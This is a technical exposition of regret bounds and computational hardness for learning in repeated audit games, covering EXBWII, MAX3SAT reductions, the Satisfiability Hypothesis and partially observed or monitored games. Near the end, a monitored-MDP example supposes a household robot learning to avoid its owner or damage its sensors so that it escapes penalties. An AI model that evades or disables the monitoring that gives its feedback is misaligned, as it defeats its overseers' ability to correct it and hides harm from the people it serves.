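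1. Group the blocks into phases of n^(1/γ)/γ blocks each, and keep all weights constant during a phase.
2. For every possible sequence of W defender actions, choose a random block in the phase and play the sequence there, whatever the outcomes.
3. In the remaining blocks, play experts drawn according to the current weights.
4. At the end of the phase, estimate the total loss of each trace from the experiments, and update the weights.

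In the example, there are 2^12 = 4,096 action sequences and a phase has 4,096/0.25 = 16,384 blocks. To estimate the total loss of a trace over the phase, the defender looks at the block in which it played the trace's actions. The estimate is 16,384 times the loss from the last action if the outcomes matched the trace, and zero otherwise. If the outcomes match with probability 0.4 and the loss is then 0.5, the estimate is 8,192 with probability 0.4 and zero otherwise. Its average is about 3,277, which equals the true total, 16,384 × 0.4 × 0.5.

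For short traces, the defender must also average its estimates, a step that Blocki and colleagues leave out. For example, half of all sequences begin with a heavy inspection, so the defender obtains 2,048 estimates for the trace consisting of that one action.

The experiments take up a share γ of all blocks, so they can add γ to average regret. Together with the effect of the starting states, they can leave average regret of up to 2γ however long the game lasts. The table shows how γ affects the algorithm for m = 3, two actions and two outcomes.

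| γ | Rounds per block | Traces | Action sequences | Rounds per phase | Regret that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 21,840 | 64 | 768 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 89 million | 4,096 | 196,608 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 6 × 10^18 | 1.1 billion | 3.2 × 10^11 | 0.2 |

The first row guarantees nothing, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 1. In the second row, a hospital that audits daily would update its weights once every 538 years. Blocki and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, any efficient algorithm needs some tolerance when actions are hidden.

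### Correcting the bound for hidden actions

The published statements of the bound for EXBWII disagree with each other. In the 2018 version of the paper, the second term does not contain T, so it would never shrink, and where the appendix should restate the theorem it repeats the one for BW. In the version from 2013, Blocki and colleagues do divide by T. The bound there is

2γ + O((m n^(1/γ)/γ²) · √((m n^(1/γ)/γ) · n ln N/T)).

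The proof in the appendix leads to a different formula. Let L = m n^(1/γ)/γ² be the number of rounds in a phase. The algorithm updates its weights T/L times, and a strategy can lose up to L in each phase. The bound for weighted majority then gives a total regret of order L · √((T/L) · n ln N) in addition to the 2γ per round. Dividing by T gives an average of

2γ + O(√(L n ln N/T)).

A strategy's estimated loss can be far larger than L in a single phase, but its mean square is of order L², which is enough for this bound. The 2013 formula has γ instead of γ² under the root, and it gives roughly the regret per phase, which is L times the regret per round.

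For m = 3 and γ = 0.25, ignoring constant factors, the second term of the 2013 formula falls to 0.1 after about 4 × 10^21 rounds, compared with 4.5 × 10^11 for the corrected formula. BW doesn't see the attacker's actions either, but it needs far fewer rounds in this game because its list contains only 256 experts.

Later algorithms do not need to set blocks aside for experiments. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies a player who repeatedly plays a game with a tree of possible moves and sees its own payoffs and observations, but not its opponent's actions. The paper's algorithm learns from every game by importance weighting. To ensure it explores the whole tree, it uses a policy that chooses each action in proportion to the number of later decision points that action can lead to. The algorithm's regret over T games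 is about √(X A T), where X is the number of decision points and A is the number of actions at each.

If each block counts as one game, X · A is the number of traces, and the example would take about 10^11 rounds, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on block length. That is only about four times faster than EXBWII, but half of the remaining regret disappears because there are no separate experiments.

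*Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Maiti, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs even less feedback. The player chooses a path through a network and learns only the total loss along it. The paper shows that the method also applies to games with a tree of moves, so a hospital could learn from just its total loss over a whole block.

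### Replacing payoffs with estimates from outcomes

All of these algorithms need some information about payoffs. In the proof for EXBWII, the defender multiplies the loss it observed in an experiment by the number of blocks in the phase. A hospital that counts undetected thefts as losses does not observe that loss. Blocki and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their proof still works if the hospital can replace the loss with an unbiased estimate based on outcomes.

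Partial monitoring suggests when this is possible. Let ℓ(σ, d, a) be the loss in state σ when the defender plays d and the attacker plays a. For each σ and d, the hospital needs numbers v(c, o), one for each of its own actions c and each outcome o, such that for every attacker action a

Σ over c and o of Pr(o | c, a) · v(c, o) = ℓ(σ, d, a) + h(a).

The term h(a) can be any function of the attacker's action, but it must be the same for all σ and d. An oblivious attacker plays the same actions whatever the defender does, so h(a) adds the same total to every strategy's loss and cancels out of the regret. The hospital can use outcomes of other actions c because EXBWII plays every sequence of actions, including, for each trace, the sequences that end in a different action.

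Whether such numbers exist depends on how the losses arise.

- If the hospital knows that outsiders expose 30% of thefts, it can count each exposure as 3.33 thefts, as in a game without states. If a theft causes twice the loss when the last three cycles include a violation, it can count 6.67 in those states. The larger estimates increase the number of rounds the algorithm needs, by a factor of up to 3.33² = 11 in the first case.
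- If the hospital does not know the share of thefts that outsiders expose, and no action reveals it, no suitable numbers exist.
- Suppose some thefts never come to light, but each causes the same loss whatever the hospital does and whatever the state. The hospital can ignore them, because h(a) absorbs the whole loss.
- Suppose these hidden thefts cause twice the loss in cycles that follow a publicised violation. Then h(a) cannot absorb the loss, because it differs between states.

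The last case shows how states make the problem harder. The defender has to compare the losses in different states as well as the losses from different actions, because its strategy affects which states it visits. A hospital that inspects heavily may publicise more violations and so spend more time in the state where hidden thefts do more damage. Whether heavy inspection is worthwhile then depends on how common hidden thefts are, which the hospital cannot learn from any outcome.

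## Why exact learning is computationally hard when actions are hidden

When the attacker's actions are hidden, every efficient algorithm must have some regret, as EXBWII does. Blocki and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm with too little regret could also be used to solve MAX3SAT, a logic problem believed to have no fast algorithm.

### The 7/8 limit

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three literals joined by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation, and each variable is either true (1) or false (0). The clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" is false only if x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. MAX3SAT asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

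Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three of its literals are false, which has probability 1/8. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to beat this by any fixed margin. According to *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* (2026), this is true even of formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause. If a polynomial-time algorithm could always satisfy 88% of the clauses in such formulas, it could be used to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, in polynomial time as well.

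### A game played on a formula

Blocki and colleagues turn a formula into a bounded-memory game. The attacker leads the game through a fixed cycle of states, one for each variable, and each trip through the cycle is a phase. For each phase, the attacker draws a clause at random, and the defender gives each variable a value as it comes up, without knowing the clause. The defender earns 1 if these values satisfy the clause. The attacker is oblivious, meaning that its draws don't depend on the defender's actions.

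Every round produces two outcomes, a bit and a flag. The attacker chooses the bit, and the defender can identify the current variable from the last m bits. For example, if m = 2 and the attacker repeats 0, 0, 1, 1, the last two bits, newest first, cycle through (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first three patterns can stand for x1, x2 and x3, and (1, 1) can mark the start of a new phase. A repeating sequence that produces every m-bit pattern once per cycle is called a De Bruijn sequence. One exists for every m, so ten bits are enough for 1,023 variables and the start marker.

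The flag shows whether the defender has already collected its reward. The defender can assign 0 or 1, or it can pass. The attacker, besides its bit, plays a number:

- 1 if setting the current variable to 1 satisfies the clause,
- 0 if setting it to 0 does,
- 2 if the variable is not in the clause,
- 3 in the one round that starts a new phase.

| Flag before the round | Defender | Attacker's number | Payoff | New flag |
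|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | assigns 0 or 1 | the same | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | assigns 0 or 1 | different | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 | passes | any | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | assigns 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | −1 | 1 if the same, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | assigns 0 or 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty in the fourth row makes up for the game's short memory. Blocki and colleagues adapted their proof from one by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, which uses a game whose state can depend on as many past actions as there are states. In a bounded-memory game, a phase may last 1,024 rounds while the state covers only the last ten, so the state can't show whether the defender earned a reward 500 rounds ago. An oblivious attacker can't keep track of it either. The defender therefore has to preserve the record itself, by passing in every remaining round to keep the flag at 1. If it lets the flag fall to 0 before the next phase, it loses 1, which cancels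 any second reward, so it can never earn more than 1 in a phase.

The flag ensures that only one true literal in the clause counts, so the best action in one state depends on the actions in the others. Without the flag, the game would be easy, because the defender would earn 1 for every true literal and could treat each variable separately by choosing the value that appears in more clauses.

### One phase with three variables

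There are eight possible clauses that contain x1, x2 and x3, and each of the eight assignments violates exactly one of them. If a formula contains all of these clauses except "not x1 or not x2 or x3", the assignment x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 satisfies all seven, and every other assignment satisfies six.

Suppose the defender uses the best assignment and the attacker draws the clause "not x1 or x2 or not x3". The flag is still 1 from the previous phase.

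| Last two bits | Variable | Flag | Attacker's number | Defender | Payoff | New flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | none | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | x3 | 1 | 0 | pass | 0 | 1 |

Setting x3 to 0 in the last round would also have made a literal true, but would have brought a penalty.

A defender who follows this assignment earns 1 in every phase, or 0.25 per round. A defender who draws a new random assignment each phase earns 7/8 per phase, or 0.219 per round. The per-round difference is 1/8 divided by the length of a phase. With three variables, a defender can find the best assignment by trying all eight, but with 999 variables there are about 5 × 10^300 assignments.

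### From a good defender to a good solver

Three claims connect regret in this game to MAX3SAT.

1. If an assignment satisfies a share 1 − β of the clauses, some fixed strategy earns at least 1 − β per phase on average. It assigns those values while the flag is 0, passes while the flag is 1, and plays 0 in the round that starts a phase.
2. A defender with low enough regret must therefore earn more than 7/8 per phase. Suppose some assignment satisfies every clause and a phase lasts 1,000 rounds. The best fixed strategy earns 0.001 per round. A defender whose regret is at most 0.0001 per round loses at most 0.1 per phase by comparison, so it earns at least 0.9.
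3. If an efficient defender earns α per phase on average, an efficient randomised algorithm can use it to find an assignment that satisfies at least a share α of the clauses in expectation.

The algorithm in the third claim knows the formula, so it can play the attacker's part itself. It works as follows.

1. Play the game against the defender for as many phases as the defender needs to learn.
2. At the start of each phase, make a copy of the defender as it is at that moment.
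3. Take the copy through all the variables, and tell it after each one that the flag is still 0.
4. Read the copy's actions as an assignment and count the clauses it satisfies.
5. At the end, return the best assignment found.

Until the real defender satisfies the clause, it sees the same things as its copy. So if the defender earns a reward, the copy's assignment must satisfy the clause too. The copy has learned nothing about which clause the attacker drew, so the chance that its assignment satisfies that clause is the share of all clauses that the assignment satisfies. The defender's average payoff per phase is at most the average of these shares.

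Two details in the published proof need fixing. First, the pseudocode adds the outcomes of the misinformed run to the game's history, which would distort what the defender learns in later phases. Keeping the copy separate from the real game, as above, avoids this. Second, a defender who passes while the flag is 0 sets it to 1, so reporting a 0 would be neither true nor plausible. But this defender can earn at most 0 in that phase, so the algorithm can fill in the remaining variables at random.

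### Hidden actions, visible payoffs

The proof needs hidden actions for the third claim. Suppose that x5 appears unnegated in the clauses that contain x1 and negated in the clauses that contain x3. A defender who saw the attacker's numbers would know which kind of clause it was facing by the time it reached x5, and could set x5 to 1 in some phases and to 0 in others. It might then earn 1 in every phase even if no single assignment satisfied all the clauses, so we could learn nothing about MAX3SAT from its success.

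The hardness does not come from hiding the payoffs. As the payoff table shows, the defender can almost always work out its payoff from the flags and its own action. The exception is when the flag was 1, the defender assigned a value, and the new flag is 0. The payoff is then 0 if a new phase has just begun and −1 otherwise, and a defender who knows the length of the cycle can tell which by counting rounds. Announcing the payoffs would not help, because they are all 0 in the misinformed run and the algorithm can announce them too. The result therefore also applies to a hospital that counts only the violations it detects and always knows its own payoff.

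Nor does the defender lack data in this game. If it tries random assignments, it can estimate how often each combination of values for three variables goes with an unsatisfied clause. A polynomial number of phases is enough, and these rates determine how many clauses any complete assignment would satisfy. A defender with unlimited computing time could then search for the best one. (In other games the data themselves are the limit.)

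### How small an error is out of reach

Blocki and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns games with n states, hidden actions and an oblivious attacker, with regret measured against all fixed strategies. For every β > 0 and every γ below 1/(8n^β), no efficient algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls to γ, unless NP = RP. An efficient algorithm here is one whose total running time, and therefore number of rounds, is polynomial in n and in the precision with which it approaches γ. RP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it may sometimes miss a solution but never reports one that doesn't exist. If NP and RP were equal, every problem in NP, including 3-SAT, would have a fast randomised algorithm.

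The argument so far gives a limit of about 1/(8n), because a phase takes up the whole cycle. To raise this limit, Blocki and colleagues use a formula with only n^β variables and let many states stand for the same variable. This shortens the phases, so the defender loses more per round by missing a reward. With about a million states (2^20) and β = 1/2, the formula has 1,024 variables, and the limit rises from 0.00000012 to 0.00012. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n also runs in time polynomial in n^β, so the formula remains hard.

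The theorem describes what happens as games grow and gives no limit for any particular game. With a million states and β = 0.1, the formula would have four variables and the limit would be 0.03, but a defender could immediately find the best assignment for four variables.

This hardness is compatible with efficient algorithms that tolerate a constant error, because in the hard games even a defender who always passes has little regret per round. That defender earns nothing, but its regret is at most 1 per phase. If phases last 1,000 rounds, its regret is at most 0.001 per round, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. To reach the errors in Theorem 1, EXBWII would need a γ of order 1/n^β. Its running time, n^(O(1/γ)), would then be exponential in a power of n.

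| Error as n grows | EXBWII's running time | Does an efficient algorithm exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | polynomial | Yes, compared with block strategies |
| 1/log n | n^(O(log n)) | Open |
| Below 1/(8n^β) | n^(O(n^β)) | Not unless NP = RP |

### Attackers who react

If the defender sees the attacker's actions and the attacker is oblivious, the proof fails, and it is not known whether exact learning is hard. If the attacker instead reacts to the last round, Blocki and colleagues can make the proof work again.

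In the modified game, each variable comes up in two consecutive rounds, and the state records the defender's last action. In the first round, the attacker always plays 2, the number that means the variable is not in the clause. In the second, it repeats the value the defender has just assigned if that value satisfies the clause, and otherwise plays 2 again. The defender earns its reward by assigning the same satisfying value in both rounds. Until then it sees only 2s, whichever clause the attacker has drawn. The attacker hides its intentions by waiting for the defender to act first, which makes its visible actions as uninformative as hidden ones. An employee could do the same by waiting to see the last audit before deciding whether to snoop.

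This attacker is 1-adaptive because it forgets everything after every second round. The next table shows the resulting classification when the comparison includes all fixed strategies.

| Regret | Hidden actions | Visible actions |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0, oblivious attacker | Exact learning is hard; constant error is feasible | Exact learning is open; constant error is feasible |
| k ≥ 1 | Exact learning is hard; constant error is open | Exact learning is hard; constant error is open |
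| Unlimited k | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that no algorithm works, however slow. The two "feasible" entries come from EXBWII and EXBW, whose proofs cover only block strategies. If the hospital instead compares itself with a short list of strategies, BW is efficient for any fixed k, whether the attacker's actions are hidden or visible.

### The theorem that lost its assumption

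Theorem 1 leaves open whether efficient algorithms can reach errors that shrink more slowly than every 1/n^β. Theorem 2 was meant to rule this out for errors below 1/(8 log² n). It assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which is that no randomized algorithm can solve 3-SAT with v variables in 2^(o(v)) time, where o(v) is any function that grows more slowly than v.

The proof uses a formula with only v = log² n variables. For 2^20 states, that is 400. An efficient defender takes n^c steps for some constant c, and

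n^c = 2^(c · log n) = 2^(c√v).

If beating the 7/8 limit takes longer than this for every c, no efficient defender can do it.

In October 2026, the hypothesis was shown to be false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input, and OpenAI independently announced its own. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. Since a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one, the randomised hypothesis is also false. Theorem 2 therefore no longer supports its hardness conclusion, although, as Fortnow (2026) points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false.

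Theorem 1 stands, because it assumes only that NP and RP differ. The new algorithms are far from polynomial, and P versus NP is among the problems that remain unsolved in Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). (A proof that NP and RP differ would settle that problem, because RP contains P.)

The new algorithms also don't help defenders learn faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

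### A weaker assumption

The proof of Theorem 2 needs much less than the hypothesis it assumed. It would be enough if beating the 7/8 limit took longer than 2^(c√v) for every constant c. The new running time for 3-SAT is

2^(O(v · log log v/√(log v))).

For a trillion variables, the exponent is about 8 × 10^11 (ignoring the constant factor and taking logarithms to base 2), while √v is a million. The same is true of solving MAX3SAT exactly, for which *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of 2^(O(m/√(log m))) with m clauses.

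*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(v^(1−ε))) time. The new algorithms are consistent with it because their exponent grows faster than v^c for every constant c < 1. One day after OpenAI's announcement, Manurangsi proposed an equivalent assumption in a revision of *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016), whose results had relied on the refuted hypothesis.

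Blocki and colleagues infer the running time from Håstad's result that approximating MAX3SAT better than 7/8 is NP-hard. That result alone is not enough to extend an assumption about 3-SAT to approximate MAX3SAT, because translating 3-SAT into the approximation problem could make formulas much longer. If the translation squared their length, a method that took 2^(√L) time on translated formulas of length L would take exponential time in the length of the original formula, which is consistent with the assumption about 3-SAT.

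Brunner and colleagues avoid this by using a translation by Dinur that lengthens formulas by only a polylogarithmic factor. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, there is a constant ρ > 0 such that no algorithm running in O(2^(m^(1−ε))) time can distinguish formulas whose m clauses can all be satisfied at the same time from formulas in which at most a fraction 1 − ρ of the clauses can be. They show that this also holds for randomised algorithms if the hypothesis holds for randomised algorithms.

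This restores Theorem 2 with ρ in place of 1/8. A defender whose error was below ρ/log² n would distinguish the two kinds of formula in 2^(O(√v)) time, contradicting the randomised version of the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues do not give a value for ρ, so the restored theorem establishes how fast this threshold shrinks as n grows, but not its value for a given n.

The new assumption also gives a stronger theorem. If the formula has v = (log n)^1.1 variables, an efficient defender runs in 2^(O(v^0.91)) time, which the assumption still rules out. Under this assumption, then, no efficient defender can achieve an error below ρ/(log n)^1.1, and the same argument works for any power above 1. Blocki and colleagues had asked whether the limit could be raised to about 1/log n, and this result comes close.

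The Satisfiability Hypothesis is unproved, and there is reason for caution because a stronger hypothesis, on which hundreds of results depended, turned out to be false. But the argument would still hold if the Satisfiability Hypothesis were only partly wrong. For example, if the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT formulas of length L took about 2^(L^0.3) time, an efficient defender still could not reach errors of order 1/(log n)^4.

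## What a defender must observe to match the best fixed strategy

In the game built from MAX3SAT formulas, the defender soon has enough data to find the best fixed strategy, but not enough computing time. In other games, the data itself is insufficient. Tian and colleagues prove that if the defender sees the states and its own payoffs but not the attacker's actions, it may have to play for an exponentially long time before its average regret starts to fall.

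Their games consist of K episodes of H steps each. A hospital has episodes if, say, its residents arrive together, stay for four weeks and leave together. Each rotation is then an episode of 20 working days. A fixed strategy assigns one action to each state at each step, and the attacker's policy gives the probability of each attacker action at each state and step. If the defender plays μ_k in episode k and the attacker plays ν_k, regret is

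max over f of Σ V(f, ν_k) − Σ V(μ_k, ν_k),

where V is the expected total payoff from one episode and f is a fixed strategy. The formula keeps the attacker's policies as they were, but not its actions, so the attacker reacts to f until the end of the episode. This is k-adaptive regret with windows of H rounds.

### The combination lock

Tian and colleagues construct a game that works like a combination lock. It has two states, 0 and 1, and the defender's two actions are also 0 and 1. The attacker has a secret H-bit code that stays the same in every episode. Before each episode, the attacker also chooses a secret label, 0 or 1, for each step by tossing a coin. The defender is on the right path as long as the state matches the label for the current step.

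- The defender starts each episode on the path with probability 1/2.
- To stay on it, the defender must play the code's bit for that step in state 0, and the opposite bit in state 1.
- After a mistake, the defender cannot return to the path in that episode.
- Only the end of the episode pays. The payoff is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε on the path and 1/2 − ε off it, and otherwise 0.

Suppose the code is 1, 0, 1 and the defender starts on the path.

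| Step | Code | Secret label | State | Action that stays on the path | Defender's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |

The mistake in step 2 led to state 0 instead of state 1. The defender can't tell, because the secret label was set by a coin toss, and state 0 would have been just as likely without the mistake. The states are random whatever the defender does, so the transitions carry no information. The only useful feedback is the final payoff, which is higher on average only if every action fitted the code.

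Each episode therefore amounts to one guess at the whole code. In state 0 the defender guesses the bit it plays, and in state 1 it guesses the opposite bit, so the defender in the table guessed 1, 1, 1. A correct guess earns 0.5 on average, because half of all episodes start off the path, and any other guess earns 0.5 − ε. This is a bandit problem with 2^H actions. No bandit algorithm can beat regret of order √(K N) with N actions, so regret in this game is at least of order

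min(√(2^H K), K).

For H = 20, there are 1,048,576 codes. Ignoring constant factors, regret grows in proportion to K for the first million episodes, which the hospital with four-week rotations would need about 80,000 years to complete. Throughout this period, the attacker can set ε to 1/4, so that the right code earns 0.5 per episode and every other code earns 0.25. With H = 5, there are only 32 codes, so short episodes are much less of a problem.

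Unlimited computing power does not help the defender, because its data are equally likely under every code it has not yet tried. Knowing the rules of the game, including the transition function, does not help either, because the code is part of the attacker's policy. The defender can still run Exp3 over all fixed strategies, as BW does, and its average regret will eventually approach zero. But with two states, two actions and 20 steps, there are 2^40 fixed strategies, about 1.1 trillion.

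An attacker that only wanted to do harm would have no reason to behave like this. It could keep the defender off the path in every episode and never reward the right code. The regret in this game comes from missing a reward that the attacker did not have to offer, which is an argument for a less demanding benchmark.

### Seeing the attacker's actions

This particular lock would be easy to open if the defender saw the attacker's actions. Two of the attacker's four actions fix the next state, and the other two let the defender's action decide it. The attacker uses the second pair only while the defender is on the path, so the attacker's next action would show whether the defender had just made a mistake. The defender could then work out the code bit by bit. Half of the episodes start on the path, and each of those reveals at least one new bit, so about 40 episodes would be enough to learn nearly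 all of a 20-bit code.

Other games remain just as hard when the defender sees the attacker's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, describe one in which the players take turns and the state after the attacker's turn is the action it took, so a defender who sees the states learns nothing more from seeing the actions. The attacker has a secret sequence of defender actions and remembers whether the defender has followed it so far. The attacker takes the same action in every turn until the last, when the defender receives 1 if it followed the whole sequence and 0 if not. With four actions and H/2 turns, there are 4^(H/2) = 2^H sequences to try.

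Regret in this game is at least of order min(K, 2^H). The attacker plays the same policy in every episode, but it is hard to learn against because it remembers what happened earlier in the episode. A hospital would face such an attacker if an employee kept track of every audit during a rotation and decided only on the last day whether to steal.

A second construction uses an attacker without memory. The attacker has H policies that depend only on the current state and step, and it picks one at random before each episode. The defender sees the attacker's actions but not which policy it picked. The defender's regret is then at least of order min(K, 2^H)/H.

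Seeing the attacker's actions still helps. A defender who knows its payoff function can use them to calculate its payoff, even after a theft that nobody else discovers, and it can learn the transition function. But to evaluate a different strategy, the defender needs to know what the attacker would have done in the states that strategy would have reached, and it sees only what the attacker did in the states that occurred.

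### Seeing the attacker's policy

Liu, Wang and Jin therefore consider a defender who learns the attacker's whole policy at the end of each episode. The defender can then evaluate every strategy on a list, including those it did not play. Their algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Draw a strategy from the current weights, play it for an episode, and record the states and both players' actions.
2. For every strategy on the list, estimate what it would have earned against the revealed policy. The estimate uses the transition frequencies observed so far, plus a bonus for pairs of actions that the players have rarely taken in a given state.
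3. Increase each strategy's weight exponentially with its estimate.

This is weighted majority with estimated payoffs. The revealed policy provides full information about the attacker, so the defender has only the transitions left to learn. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n visits. Compared with all fixed strategies, regret is at most about

√(H^4 S² A K),

where S is the number of states and A is the number of pairs of actions, one for each player. The attacker may have any amount of memory within the episode.

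The advantage over the lock depends on the length of the episodes. With two states and eight pairs of actions, as in the lock, the bound falls to a tenth of the highest possible payoff after about 3,200 · H² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For H = 20, that is 1.3 million episodes, no fewer than it takes to try every code. For H = 40, it is about 5 million episodes, while the lock has 1.1 trillion codes.

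An attacker's policy is hard to obtain. Access logs record what an employee did, but not what they would have done if the hospital had audited more heavily. A hospital might recover a complete policy if the attacker was a program and investigators found its code.

The result also depends on which strategies the defender is compared with. These can include strategies with memory, which can use everything that has happened in the episode. Liu, Wang and Jin give a second algorithm for this benchmark. Its regret is about N√K if the attacker uses N different policies, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the game. The defender need not know these policies in advance, and its average regret still approaches zero if N grows more slowly than √K.

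If the attacker has 2^H policies, no defender can match this benchmark, even when the attacker reveals each policy it plays. Liu, Wang and Jin prove this with a game that has one state and two actions for each player. The defender earns 1 if its last action matches the attacker's last action, and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses every action by tossing a fair coin, so any defender earns 0.5 per episode on average. Suppose H = 20 and the players have played 100 episodes. The chance that any two episodes began with the same 19 attacker actions is below 1%, so in hindsight some strategy would almost certainly have predicted every last action from the 19 before it. The defender's regret is therefore 0.5 per episode, although no defender could have done better. Regret is this high because the benchmark includes so many strategies that one of them almost always fits the attacker's random actions.

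Revealing the attacker's policy removes the statistical obstacle, but the computational one remains. The algorithm for fixed strategies stores a weight for each strategy, which is impractical when there are 2^40 of them. Liu, Wang and Jin show that no polynomial-time algorithm can make average regret vanish at a useful rate, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This is true even if the defender knows the transitions and the attacker only uses a small set of policies that the defender also knows. The proof reduces 3-SAT to finding the best fixed strategy against an attacker who picks one of several policies at random.

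### Seeing a replay when the state is hidden

So far the defender has always seen the state. In a partially observable Markov game, neither player sees it. Instead, each player receives its own observation at every step, which may contain some information about the state. For example, an insider might know which accounts they have broken into, while the hospital sees only alerts.

Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, show that such a defender can fail against an even weaker benchmark. Their benchmark is the value of the game, meaning the payoff that a defender with full knowledge of the game could guarantee against any attacker. They construct games in which regret against this value is exponential in the size of the game. The setting seems favourable in other respects:

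- the attacker plays one fixed policy, and the defender knows it,
- the defender knows the transitions,
- the two players' observations, taken together, identify the state.

The defender doesn't know how states produce observations, and it sees only its own share of them.

A replay of both players' observations and actions after each episode can solve this problem. With these replays, an algorithm by Liu, Szepesvári and Jin has regret of order √K over K episodes, measured against the value of the game. It keeps every model of the game that fits the replays almost as well as the best one. Before each episode, it calculates how much the defender could guarantee in each of these models, picks the model with the highest guarantee, and plays the strategy that achieves it.

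The defender can compare models without knowing the attacker's policy. Under each model, the probability of a replay is the probability that the attacker would choose the recorded actions given the observations, multiplied by the probability that the game would produce those observations given the actions. The first factor is the same for every model, so it cancels in the comparison.

The method requires that different probability distributions over the states always produce different distributions of joint observations. If the defender needs observations from two consecutive steps to tell states apart, low regret is impossible in general, even with replays. Replays also do not help the defender match the best fixed strategy. Liu, Wang and Jin's exponential bound already applies to games with visible states and actions, which are a special case of this model.

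For a hospital, a replay would be a forensic reconstruction of everything an insider saw and did. It contains less information than the insider's policy, which also covers what the insider would have done in other circumstances, but far more than an audit usually reveals.

### Limiting what the attacker controls

In the lock, the attacker influences both the payoffs and the transitions. If the attacker influences only one of them, the defender can match the best fixed strategy without any extra information.

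Suppose first that the attacker sets the payoffs but does not influence the transitions. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour solved this problem for a defender who knows the transitions and learns all payoffs after each round. Their method runs an algorithm such as weighted majority separately in each state, using the long-term value of each action instead of its immediate payoff. According to Tian and colleagues, Jin and colleagues extended the result in 2019 to a defender who does not know the transitions and sees only the payoffs it receives. Regret is of order √K, with factors polynomial in the size of the game.

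This works because the defender can learn fixed transitions from experience. It can then estimate how likely each strategy is to reach each state, and use importance weighting to estimate what the strategy would earn there. Feedback about one state and step helps evaluate every strategy that passes through it, so the defender doesn't have to try whole sequences of actions.

The town with tourists who stay for a week is such a game, because its state, whether the tourists have already seen high inspection during their visit, depends only on the police chief. The tourists' reactions affect the chief's payoff in each state. A chief who sees these payoffs can therefore learn to inspect on the first day of each visit. A hospital whose state records detected violations is not such a game, because employees influence the state by deciding whether to snoop.

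In the opposite case, the attacker alone controls the transitions. Mannor and Shimkin analysed games of this kind in 2003. The defender's actions have no effect on later states, so the best fixed strategy is simply the action with the highest average payoff in each state. Against an oblivious attacker, the defender can run a separate copy of Exp3 in each state. If state s occurs T_s times, the total regret is at most

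Σ over s of 2.63√(T_s N ln N) ≤ 2.63√(S T N ln N),

where N is the number of actions. (The sum is largest when all S states occur equally often.) With eight states and two actions, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 7,700 rounds, or 21 years of daily audits. This leaves out a small additional cost, because the defender doesn't know in advance how often each state will occur. BW needs hundreds of millions of rounds for the same number of states and actions, even with the best block length, because it treats the 256 fixed strategies as unrelated.

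A hospital would fit this case if its state recorded only patient complaints and its audits did not affect the number of complaints. But audits that do not affect later violations would be of little use for deterrence.

### Payoffs that appear only in some states

All of these positive results assume that the defender sees its payoffs or can calculate them. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption for Markov decision processes, which are stochastic games with one player. It presents the original version of the model in which a monitor with its own states determines when the player sees its payoff, sometimes with a penalty for seeing it.

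One of the paper's examples is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is still bad. A robot that counted missing feedback as zero might learn to avoid its owner or damage the sensors.

A monitored process differs from partial monitoring in having states and in what the defender knows at the start. In partial monitoring, the defender knows the loss matrix and needs to find out what the attacker is doing. In a monitored process, the defender doesn't know its payoffs and can learn them only by seeing them.

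Kazemipour and colleagues gave the first bound on how long learning takes. Their algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, it looks for payoffs it has never seen. In the others, it plays the strategy that seems best if every payoff it has never seen has the lowest possible value. For each action in each state, it also calculates how likely it could still be that another attempt will reveal the payoff. After n unsuccessful attempts, this upper limit is

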